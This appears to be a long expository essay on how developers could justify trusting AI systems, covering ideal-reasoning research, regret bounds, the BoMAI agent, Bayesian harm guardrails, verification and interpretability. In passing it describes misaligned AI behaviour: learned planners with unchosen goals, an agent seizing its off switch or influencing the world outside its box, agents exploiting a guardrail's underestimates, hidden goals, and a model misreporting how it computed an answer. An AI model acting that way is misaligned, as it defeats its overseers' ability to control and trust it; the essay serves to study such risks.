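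One of Taylor's examples was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Its top-level reasoning includes a tree search, games against itself, and the training method that adjusts the weights of its neural networks. Its subsystem reasoning is whatever one of those networks, the policy network, does to suggest promising moves, which might include some prediction of what each move would lead to. She thought that the top level explained most of AlphaGo's performance.

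More computing would make AlphaGo easier to justify. A search that reached the end of every possible game would not need a network to guide it, so it wouldn't matter how the network worked. But Taylor also described a system that more computing would make harder to justify. It learns to play video games by keeping the highest-scoring policies and combining them to make new ones. Its designers understand this selection rule completely, but given enough computing, selection would produce policies that plan ahead, and those policies would then do most of the reasoning.

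The ideal for the selection rule is the policy with the highest score on the training games. Suppose that in all of these games, points come from collecting gold coins. One policy might pursue points and another gold-coloured objects. They get exactly the same score, so the ideal doesn't distinguish between them, even with unlimited computing. But they would behave differently in a game where the gold objects are traps.

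Solomonoff induction has a similar problem, even though it is an ideal. Its rule for weighting hypotheses is exact, but the hypotheses can be any programs. Taylor expected that some of the most successful ones would contain reasoners with plans of their own. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who favoured training AI systems on human reasoning, wrote that Solomonoff induction has reliability problems like those of machine learning.

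According to Taylor, MIRI feared that planners inside a trained system would have goals that nobody had chosen. It hoped mainly to find a simple core of good reasoning and build it in at the top level. Soares said that people who understood this core could design systems in which the important reasoning happens in "transparent boxes rather than black boxes". This is a reason to study ideal reasoning only if developers build systems around the result. An ideal for reasoning would not justify a network that learned to reason in some other way. Taylor also said that nobody had yet clearly argued that MIRI's particular topics were the right way to look for the core.

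### Dewey's objections and Soares's reply

Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, explained his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). MIRI used the term highly reliable agent design, or HRAD, for research toward a complete and principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, leaving efficiency aside. One topic was logical uncertainty, or how to assign probabilities to facts that follow from what one already knows but would take too long to work out, such as a distant digit of π.

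Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. He thought some design mistakes could be catastrophic and existing ideals were unsatisfying. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI system unless they had some description of what it was doing that made them confident it was aligned, meaning it would act as its operators intended. But he doubted HRAD would provide this description.

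Dewey's main objection was that he had found no case in which a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain, fix or design a real one. Solomonoff induction was an obvious candidate, as was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which uses a similar method of prediction to choose actions that earn reward. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI's argument needed.

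Dewey also doubted that engineers could carry such a description over to a real system. If a network predicts its next input, for example, they might be able to describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, but the description might not help them understand how the network works or when it will fail. An approximation might also lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Dewey said he had gathered no evidence on whether this would happen.

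Dewey also considered expert opinion. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reviewed five HRAD papers and thought the research had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other technical work. Dewey recognised that such evidence can mislead. For example, he believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, although few professional philosophers had taken it up.

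He thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced systems. Considering researchers' lack of support as well, he gave a mature version about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if little other alignment research took place, and about 10 per cent once he allowed for other research. He preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He saw this as grounds for confidence, because a very harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. He still wanted to fund some HRAD work, because few others would support it if it turned out to be important.

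In his reply, Soares said that AIXI had limited influence because it combined ideas the field already used, such as tree search and penalties for complexity. He offered a better example of what he hoped for in machine learning's Bayesian justifications, which explain a method as a way of updating probabilities on evidence.

A standard example is the practice of adding a penalty λw² to the training loss for each weight w in a network. Suppose the loss is the total cross-entropy over the examples, and that before seeing any data we give each weight a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the probability density of the weights given the data is, apart from a constant,

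loss + Σ w²/(2σ²).

Minimising the penalised loss with λ = 1/(2σ²) therefore finds the weights with the highest probability density. A developer can now see that the penalty amounts to assuming large weights are unlikely, and can ask whether that assumption suits the problem.

In this case, a theory of ideal reasoning did help people understand a practical method. But the theory supplies only one part of a learning system, and Dewey had asked about complete descriptions. Soares was unsure whether he and Dewey disagreed or had misunderstood each other. His historical examples, which are Turing's theory of computation, Kolmogorov's foundations for probability and Shannon's work on chess, all succeeded, and he doesn't say how many attempts to lay foundations failed. They show that such work can succeed, but not how often it does, or that AI developers need it.

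### How precise the theory would have to be

Part of the disagreement was about whether intelligence has an exact theory. In September 2018, Richard Ngo, then a sceptic, named the view that it does "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on the researcher Issa Rice's wiki, he described it as "a mindset in which reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is exactly mass times velocity, whereas an organism's evolutionary fitness depends on its whole body and its surroundings, and no biologist can calculate it from a short formula. The wiki page's title begins with "something like" because the participants couldn't agree on what they were disagreeing about.

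Abram Demski of MIRI thought that rationality was closer to fitness, but he didn't think this settled whether to study it, since biologists find fitness worth studying even though it has no simple formula. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought precision mattered a lot. A programmer can write x + y in Python without thinking about the circuits that do the adding, because addition in Python almost always works as expected, and this lets people build one layer of software on another. Shah argued that an imprecise theory can still help with whatever it directly describes, but that its errors make it useless as a foundation for further layers. People would have to use MIRI's theories to learn about machine learning, and through that about advanced AI, and he didn't expect the theories to be precise enough.

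Rice, writing as riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, sorted the arguments by what the theory was supposed to achieve:

| Aim | What the theory must provide |
|---|---|
| Clear up confusion | Better concepts for finding and explaining safety problems, even if they are imprecise |
| Build an agent from the ground up | A theory precise enough for people to design at least one agent they understand |
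| Analyse any agent | A way to predict roughly what an arbitrary agent will do, including one that came from machine learning |

Ngo said he was excited about work to clear up confusion, but wanted it to use more cognitive science and less mathematics and logic. Rob Bensinger of MIRI thought that the first two aims were approximately right, and that nobody would be able to analyse arbitrary agents in the early period of advanced AI. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI alignment, also considered analysing arbitrary agents too ambitious an aim, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. But that aim matters most for a network that has already been trained, because engineers can't judge whether to trust it from a theory that lets them build a different, better-understood agent.

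David Manheim, who later helped Rice turn the post into a paper, disagreed with its definition of a precise theory as one that supports several layers. He thought a theory is useful at other levels when people can calculate how much accuracy they lose by simplifying. For example, the formula mass times velocity for momentum is slightly wrong, but engineers can use relativity to calculate the error. For a navigation satellite moving at about 3.9 kilometres per second, the error is less than one part in ten billion, so they can safely ignore it. An unbounded justification needs a similar estimate of the gap between the ideal and the practical algorithm.

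Kosoy described a plan with nearly the same structure as an unbounded justification. Researchers would define alignment mathematically, prove that some impractical algorithm satisfies the definition, and then give informal and experimental reasons to think that a practical algorithm is just as well aligned. She compared this to Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action in each situation. In the original version, the estimates provably converge to the right values. Kosoy knew of no such proof for deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network instead of a table of estimates. Shah was more optimistic about this plan than about HRAD because it deals directly with the system that people would eventually build.

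### Ngo's change of mind

Ngo has since adopted a position very close to the one he criticised in 2018. He now works on agent foundations, a broader name for this kind of research, after dismissing it for most of his first five years in AI safety. In August 2026, he called it the only part of alignment research that consistently aims at deep scientific progress. He also criticised Dewey for relying on the judgement of AI researchers who did not yet take the risks of advanced AI seriously.

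When a reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics, Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. A subject can look messy just because nobody understands it yet, so the apparent messiness of intelligence is weaker evidence against a simple theory than the objection assumes. But this doesn't show that such a theory exists, and Ngo acknowledged that not every field has turned out to have one.

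He also said that AI developers had come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Capabilities could therefore advance before anyone had an ideal solution, which fits what Soares had told Taylor. It is harder to judge from this record whether safety requires an ideal solution first. A reader who had contributed to an early result in agent foundations told Ngo that he saw little connection between the field and the AI systems now being developed. Ngo counts MIRI's decision theory among the field's deep insights, along with a result about cooperation between programs that can prove things about each other. But he says nobody has yet built on them in ways that make their depth obvious, so they aren't the precedent Dewey was looking for in 2017.

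## The view that the practical algorithm needs a proven bound

Engineers can safely use the simple formula for momentum because they can calculate how far it is from the exact one. Some researchers similarly think that an ideal justifies a practical learning algorithm only if a theorem limits the distance between them. Vanessa Kosoy has worked out what such a theorem could look like for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions.

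### Regret against a Bayesian benchmark

Kosoy's ideal is a Bayesian agent. It starts with a prior over possible environments, updates that prior after each observation, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Developers may never build this agent, because it needs too much computation, but it can serve as a benchmark. Researchers can prove how well it performs and then prove how much worse a practical algorithm does.

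The usual measure is regret. Let V*(μ, T) be the expected total reward over T steps for someone who knows from the start that the environment is μ and acts as well as possible. Let V(μ, T) be the algorithm's expected total. Bayesian regret averages the shortfall over environments, weighted by the prior P:

BR(T) = Σ P(μ) [V*(μ, T) − V(μ, T)].

Among algorithms that start without knowing μ, the Bayesian agent with prior P has the lowest Bayesian regret. An algorithm's regret vanishes if BR(T)/T goes to zero, so the total may keep growing, but only more slowly than T (sublinearly).

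Suppose a chess program chooses between openings A and B before each game. One wins 60 per cent of games and the other 40, and the program gives each possibility a prior of one half. A gets a point when it wins or when B fails to win, and B gets a point otherwise. Both openings give equally good evidence, so the Bayesian agent plays whichever has more points and tosses a coin when they are level. If A is really better, it gets the point in 60 per cent of games. By the theory of random walks, an average of 5 games in an endless series will start with the scores level and 10 with B ahead. The agent therefore plays B about 12.5 times. Each of those games reduces the expected number of wins by 0.2, for a total regret of 2.5 wins. A program that alternates between the openings loses an average of 0.1 wins per game forever.

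| Games played | Total regret when alternating | Total regret of the Bayesian agent | Bayesian regret per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | under 2.5 | under 0.025 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | under 2.5 | under 0.00025 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | under 2.5 | under 0.0000025 |

Harder learning problems often have regret bounds that grow like √T, where T is the number of games. A regret of √T would be 10 wins after 100 games and 1,000 wins after a million, so the regret per game would still fall from 0.1 to 0.001.

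### A bound that nobody can state yet

Kosoy claims that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes relative to some natural prior. The prior has to be natural because otherwise we could justify almost any program by choosing a prior that suits it. For example, a program that always plays opening A has no regret relative to a prior that assigns probability 1 to A being better.

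She also thinks deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, satisfies such bounds, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior or how fast the regret vanishes. She points to a result by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and colleagues, who showed that three-layer networks can learn, from a fixed set of data, everything a similar network with sufficiently smooth units can express. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said that training one network to imitate another is provably infeasible in some situations, yet networks often succeed on real problems. The real world presumably has some structure that makes it learnable, but researchers can describe that structure mathematically only in very simple cases.

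An unstated bound is a reasonable research conjecture, but it can't justify a particular system. A developer needs the prior to judge whether the bound covers the system's environment, and the rate to tell whether regret will be small after a day or only after 10^100 steps. The main evidence that such a bound exists is that networks have worked well so far, so citing it gives a developer little assurance beyond that record.

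### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A known bound may also leave out the mistakes that matter most. Most regret bounds assume either that the learner can keep starting again or that no mistake is permanent. A learner finds the best action by trying the alternatives, which is disastrous if one of them is a trap, an action with irreversible bad effects. If the worse opening also broke the chess machine for good, an agent with no other information would have an even chance of choosing it in the first game. If it did, it would lose an average of 0.6 wins in every later game. The agent's expected regret would therefore be about 0.3T, and no better learning method could avoid this.

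Kosoy's solution is to let the agent hand control to a person who can take the same actions. She assumes the person never enters a trap and takes the best action at least some of the time. The agent takes only actions it is fairly confident the person might take, and hands over control less and less often. Under these assumptions, she proved a regret bound for environments with traps and no restarts.

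For such a bound to guarantee safety, researchers would have to choose an objective on which a high score means the system is safe. Another safety researcher found this suspiciously easy, because the failures that worry people, such as an AI system seizing control of its off switch, never appear in proofs about regret. Kosoy compared the situation to cryptography, where a theorem can rule out every attack without listing any, provided its assumptions hold. The comparison is fair, but it means the safety guarantee depends entirely on the assumptions and the objective.

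Deriving a bound on harm from a bound on regret can require a further assumption. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a bound on total regret to bound excess harm, which is how much more harm a learned policy causes than the optimal one. The proof uses a margin condition, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than the alternatives. Without that limit, an algorithm could have almost no regret and still regularly choose actions that score nearly as well as the best ones but do much more harm.

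### BoMAI and proof in the limit

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) proves a safety result for BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an ideal agent meant to be highly capable but have no reason to seek power in the outside world.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Its work is divided into episodes, and it chooses actions to maximise reward in the current episode only. Opening the door ends the episode, with no reward for any steps that remain. By the time BoMAI could affect anything outside the room, its rewards for that episode are already fixed, so gaining power outside cannot increase them.

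BoMAI is a Bayesian learner that plans with its single most probable model of the world. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead. The probability of this is proportional to how much BoMAI expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1. Because the prior contains only a finite amount of uncertainty, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the mentor's episodes become rare. If V_B(i) and V_M(i) are the expected rewards in episode i under BoMAI's policy and the mentor's, then with probability 1

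lim inf (V_B(i) − V_M(i)) ≥ 0 as i → ∞.

In the long run, then, BoMAI earns at least as much as the mentor would.

BoMAI could still be unsafe in the sealed room, because it has to learn how its rewards work. One model might predict the reward the operator gives, while another might predict the number stored in the computer's memory, which somebody outside could later change. Both models fit the data equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory, but an agent using the second would have a reason to influence the outside world.

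Cohen and colleagues address this with a prior that favors models that use less memory. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory to simulate an episode has a prior weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current rewards needs more memory than the true model. Under this assumption, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. As a first check on the assumption, they looked at agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment.

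The theorem gives no episode by which BoMAI becomes safe. For the episodes before it does, Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments, such as that the agent would quickly learn that opening the door stops its rewards. They also call BoMAI "wildly intractable". The proofs require BoMAI's models to include the true environment, which could mean including every computable environment. BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

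"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" compares BoMAI to minimax, which researchers needed before they could conceive of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program. But no practical algorithm has a proven link to BoMAI, as alpha-beta pruning has to minimax. So on the view that a bound is necessary, BoMAI does not yet justify any system people could run.

### A bound on the probability of harm

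Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher who leads the nonprofit LawZero's scientific work, also begins with unlimited computing. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, he asks whether enough computing power could help people design a provably safe general AI, then looks for ways to approximate that ideal. He wants the assurances to become stronger as computing power grows.

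*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound that a guardrail could use to block an AI agent's dangerous actions. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world and updates each theory's weight by Bayes' rule. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. Nobody knows which theory is true, so the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic of the plausible ones.

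To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them by weight and keeps theory n if

wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Suppose four theories have these weights and predictions for some action:

| Theory | Weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.9 |

With α at 0.05, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and estimates the risk at 0.2. The weighted average across all four is only about 0.038. If the guardrail blocks actions with a risk above 0.1, it blocks this one, but using the average would have allowed it.

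The theorem requires α to be less than δ × P(true theory), where P is the prior. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every action at every time,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability among the theories kept.

The proof uses the reciprocal of the true theory's weight, which doesn't rise on average as data arrive. The probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior, which is more than α. The weights add up to at most 1, so the true theory always passes the test for being kept. The highest probability that any kept theory assigns is therefore at least the true probability.

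This result doesn't need independent examples or a fixed distribution. Another theorem in the paper covers independent examples. Its guardrail uses the theory with the highest product of weight and probability of harm. That theory's estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem doesn't give the number of examples this takes.

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on an imaginary slot machine with ten levers. The machine exploded if the reward exceeded a threshold. There were 1,024 possible reward rules, few enough for exact Bayesian calculation. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories. When α was large, the guardrail usually underestimated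 the risk for levers with a true explosion risk of 0.5.

### Where the difficulty went

The theorem assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior weight and that the guardrail can calculate the weights exactly. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft that the online forum LessWrong automatically rejected, objects that the hard problem has moved into the first assumption. To confirm that assumption, someone would have to check that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which the guarantee was supposed to provide.

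This objection is slightly overstated. A developer can include the true theory without knowing which one it is, for example by listing every computable theory, as Solomonoff induction does. But if the true theory's shortest program has 1,000 bits, its prior weight is 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), and a guarantee with 95 per cent confidence then needs α to be below about 5 × 10^(−303). The guardrail would have to keep nearly every theory that the data had not ruled out, and one theory that predicted disaster would be enough to block an action. In the four-theory example, lowering α to 0.01 brings in theory 4 and raises the estimated risk to 0.9. Even then, the guarantee has 95 per cent confidence only if the true theory's prior was above 0.2.

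Kosoy has worked on a different way to relax the assumption, called infra-Bayesianism. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a hypothesis can specify that every odd-numbered bit in a sequence is zero without predicting the even-numbered bits. The list of hypotheses then doesn't need to include a complete theory of everything. Bengio and colleagues also name partial theories as an open problem for their guardrail.

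*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different objection, that a system can't deduce what causes what from observation without making causal assumptions or taking actions of its own. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally come before their effects. The harm bound doesn't require the system to identify the right causal theory. If two theories predict the same observations, the data never change their relative weights, and a small enough α keeps both. But the guardrail may then block harmless actions indefinitely because it can't rule out the more alarming theory.

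Exact calculation is the more immediate obstacle. A co-author introduced the paper on the Alignment Forum, in a post also titled *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, and agreed with the likely objection that obtaining the Bayesian oracle is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the weights, and list the effect of the networks' errors as an open problem. An agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates. The theorem covers the ideal guardrail, so we still need an argument that a practical one approximates it well enough.

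Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address a different part of the problem, which is whether training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. Their predictor learns from statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. For a chosen kind of harm, they call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind a guardrail would raise the risk of that harm above a set threshold. They prove that

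P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when randomly initialised predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

It is important to compare predictors with similar losses because accurate predictors are also extremely rare among randomly chosen ones, yet training finds them. The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would need many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training does not directly favour predictors that make those errors. But training could also favour some harmless-looking property that dangerous predictors share, which would make C large. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no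 Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them.

The new bound measures harm by the probabilities that the ideal Bayesian predictor assigns given the available data, not by the true probabilities. The 2026 paper leaves open whether the predictor's probabilities adequately reflect the relevant hazards, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with the earlier assumptions.

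### What a guarantee covers

An asymptotic guarantee describes what happens eventually. BoMAI's safety theorem is one, and it allows any number of dangerous episodes at the start. A finite-sample guarantee bounds the error after a stated amount of data, such as an average error of at most 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, after 50,000 examples. That bound allows up to 10,000 errors in a million expected uses, and they could all occur in the same kind of emergency. A per-input guarantee covers every case in a stated range, so it holds for an important case in that range even if the case is atypical.

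The main harm bound applies to every action at every time, but it may fail altogether with probability up to δ. Small risks also add up. If a guardrail correctly allowed 25 actions in a row, each with a 10 per cent risk of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 93 per cent.

### Bounds for language models

In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) proved finite-sample bounds for real language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. They used the compression argument that Wilson describes for image classifiers, but they had to change the model in two ways. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's forecasts with a small share of uniform guessing, which keeps every token's probability away from zero. They also restricted training to a small set of changes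 to the weights, so that the result would fit in a small file.

Their model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, and they proved an upper bound of about 12.1 bits, which corresponds to giving the correct token a typical probability of about 1 in 4,400. The bound is "non-vacuous", meaning better than chance, but it is a very weak guarantee for a language model.

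That bound counts each document as one example. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights by counting tokens, which are far more numerous. Because tokens in a text depend on one another, the proof allows each token to depend on those before it. In exchange, the bound limits only the average loss on new next tokens drawn for the contexts in the training data, not the loss on new documents.

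Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) found, in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, that such bounds can improve as models grow. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computing often train on about 20 tokens per weight. If each weight takes 4 bits to store, the model has 0.2 bits of description per token. The simple compression bound then gives a margin of about 26 per cent of the loss's range, however large the model is. Finzi and colleagues replaced the range with a measure of how much the loss varies. This variation falls as models improve, and so does the bound on the gap between training loss and expected loss.

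These theorems give an approximation argument, but only for average prediction loss on text like the training data. A small average loss doesn't limit the harm a model might do when someone uses it as an agent.

### Checking every input in a range

Neural-network verification gives per-input guarantees. A verifier takes a trained network, a range of inputs and a property of the output, and tries to prove that the output has the property for every input in the range.

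Take a tiny network with inputs x and y and output

max(0, x + y) − max(0, x − y).

Suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, and we want to prove that the output is at least 0.7. The first term lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and the second between 0.3 and 0.7, so the output is at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. This bound is too low because it combines a low x in one term with a high x in the other. If we split the range of x at 1.0, the output is at least 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7 in the lower half and at least 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7 in the upper half. This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

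Large networks can require an enormous number of such splits. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition compares programs designed to keep this number manageable. The program α,β-CROWN, which combines tighter bounds with splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. One long-standing set of test problems uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and about 13,000 weights. In one problem, the verifier must show that the score for one advisory stays below a fixed limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The competition has also used image classifiers, including one with about 138 million weights. For these, the verifier must usually show that slightly changing the pixels doesn't change the label.

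The properties are narrow because they have to be written as conditions on numbers. A proof that small changes to a picture won't alter its label, for example, doesn't show that the label is right. Nobody has written such a condition for "this answer will not help anyone cause serious harm". Some researchers instead try to build proofs from knowledge of how a network works internally.

### Guaranteed safe AI

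*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and others, proposed extending this kind of assurance to advanced AI. The approach uses a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a safety specification that defines unacceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks whether an action or policy meets the specification according to the world model. In Bengio's guardrail, the weighted theories are the world model, the definition of harm is the specification, and the test against a risk threshold is the verifier. The guarantees may be probabilistic or asymptotic. Bengio and colleagues say it remains an open question whether and how anyone can carry out the programme.

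The standard objection is that a proof is only as good as its specification and world model. For example, an insulin pump might come with a proof that the patient's blood sugar will never fall below 4 millimoles per litre. If the world model includes meals but leaves out exercise, the patient could collapse on a run even though the proof is valid. The specification could also be flawed, since a pump that never delivers insulin might satisfy it. Alpha-beta pruning avoids both problems because the rules of chess are a complete model of the game, but no such model exists for the settings where people would use advanced AI.

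Critics can at least inspect a written model and specification, and they could notice that exercise was missing. Bengio and colleagues would also keep several interpretations of an ambiguous safety rule, each with its own probability, so that the system doesn't commit to a wrong one. The co-author who introduced their paper on the Alignment Forum described the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than "a formal proof of safety". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A theorem can support the step in that argument from the world model to a limit on risk, but developers still need evidence that the model is adequate and that the running system carries out the calculation the theorem describes.

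## The view that the mechanism must be understood

An account of the steps a trained network takes would be the most direct evidence that it carries out a particular calculation. Some researchers think people need such an account before they can trust a powerful AI system. On this view, trust depends on what the system actually computes, including in the learned parts where Taylor located subsystem reasoning, and an ideal specification describes only what it should compute.

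Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work backward from a network's weights to an algorithm that people can follow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for it in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Developers can currently discover a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei thought that looking inside the model might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically. He added that people don't use AI in many applications, such as high-stakes financial or safety-critical ones, because they can't fully set the limits of its behaviour.

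In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr described information-processing systems at three levels: the task, the algorithm that performs it, and the physical parts that run the algorithm. A cash register's task is addition. Its algorithm might add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or work in binary, and either algorithm could run on gears or transistors. An ideal specification describes the task, and a mechanism-level account describes the algorithm. We can't infer the algorithm from the task alone, because several algorithms can perform the same task.

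### Two ways to add on a clock face

Small networks trained on modular addition show this clearly. In modular addition, numbers wrap round at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock, so with a modulus of 12, 9 + 7 = 4. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how small transformers, the type of network behind language models, had learned to do it. The procedure is now called "clock".

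The network gives each number a position on a circle. With a modulus of 12, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. The angles add up to 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, the position of 4.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry. For angles a and b,

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

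sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b.

The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.866 and −0.5 for 7. The identities give −0.5 and 0.866 for the total. The network then scores every possible answer, at angle c, by

cos(a + b) cos c + sin(a + b) sin c,

which is the cosine of the angle between the total and c. The answer 4 scores 1, its neighbours 3 and 5 score 0.866, and 10, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The network picks the highest score.

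Nanda and colleagues used a modulus of 113, according to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). With 113 numbers on one circle, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could change the result. The networks therefore use several circles at once, three to eight according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). If a second circle multiplies every angle by 40, the right answer scores 1 on both circles, for a total of 2, and the best wrong answer scores about 1.91. This increases the gap from 0.0015 to 0.09.

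Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that changing the training settings could produce networks that use a different procedure. The "pizza" procedure also starts with positions on a circle, but it takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 and 7, this point is at 240 degrees, a little inside the circle. For 10 and 6, which also add up to 4, it is at 240 degrees but nearer the centre, and for 1 and 3 it is at 60 degrees, directly opposite. All three points are on one line through the centre. Each total has its own line, like a cut across a pizza, so the network can determine the answer from the line.

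The two procedures have different weak points. The numbers 5 and 11 also add up to 4, but they are on opposite sides of the circle, so the halfway point is the centre, where all the lines cross. A single pizza circle therefore gives no information about this sum, while the clock procedure scores it exactly as it scores 9 + 7. A network can compensate by using more circles, and with an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite. But an engineer looking for likely mistakes would still test different inputs depending on which procedure the network had learned.

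Whether these count as two mechanisms depends on how finely we describe them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* treats both as versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the remainders are 2 and 3, the number is 8. Each circle in the networks similarly narrows down the possible answers, and together the circles leave one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) derives the pizza's disc as a flattened projection of a doughnut-shaped arrangement, and suggests that networks may generally learn either a common shape or a projection of it. The evidence so far covers only modular addition. Even if the pattern is general, the coarser description would leave out the difference between 9 + 7 and 5 + 11.

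Researchers also cannot safely deduce the mechanism from a general theory of training. For example, the theory of neural collapse predicts that a classifier with 113 possible answers will spread them over 112 dimensions. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) contrasts this with the two-dimensional circles that studies have repeatedly found.

A network's mechanism can also change while its results on the training examples stay the same. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised their examples and only later learned to add numbers they had not seen, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The improvement looks sudden in test results, but the clock procedure grew gradually and was already present before the jump, so someone who looked only at the results would have missed it.

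### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The mechanisms of language models are much harder to identify. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single unit in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement network to imitate the units' activity using 30 million "features". Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced one another and the answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

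For 36 + 59, researchers found two routes operating in parallel. One route estimates the sum, with features for "near 36" and "near 60" activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other determines the last digit exactly, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activating a feature for a sum ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate can be off by up to four and still give 95.

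When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the trace showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and to add by a separate process. So a developer can't get a mechanism-level account just by asking the model for one.

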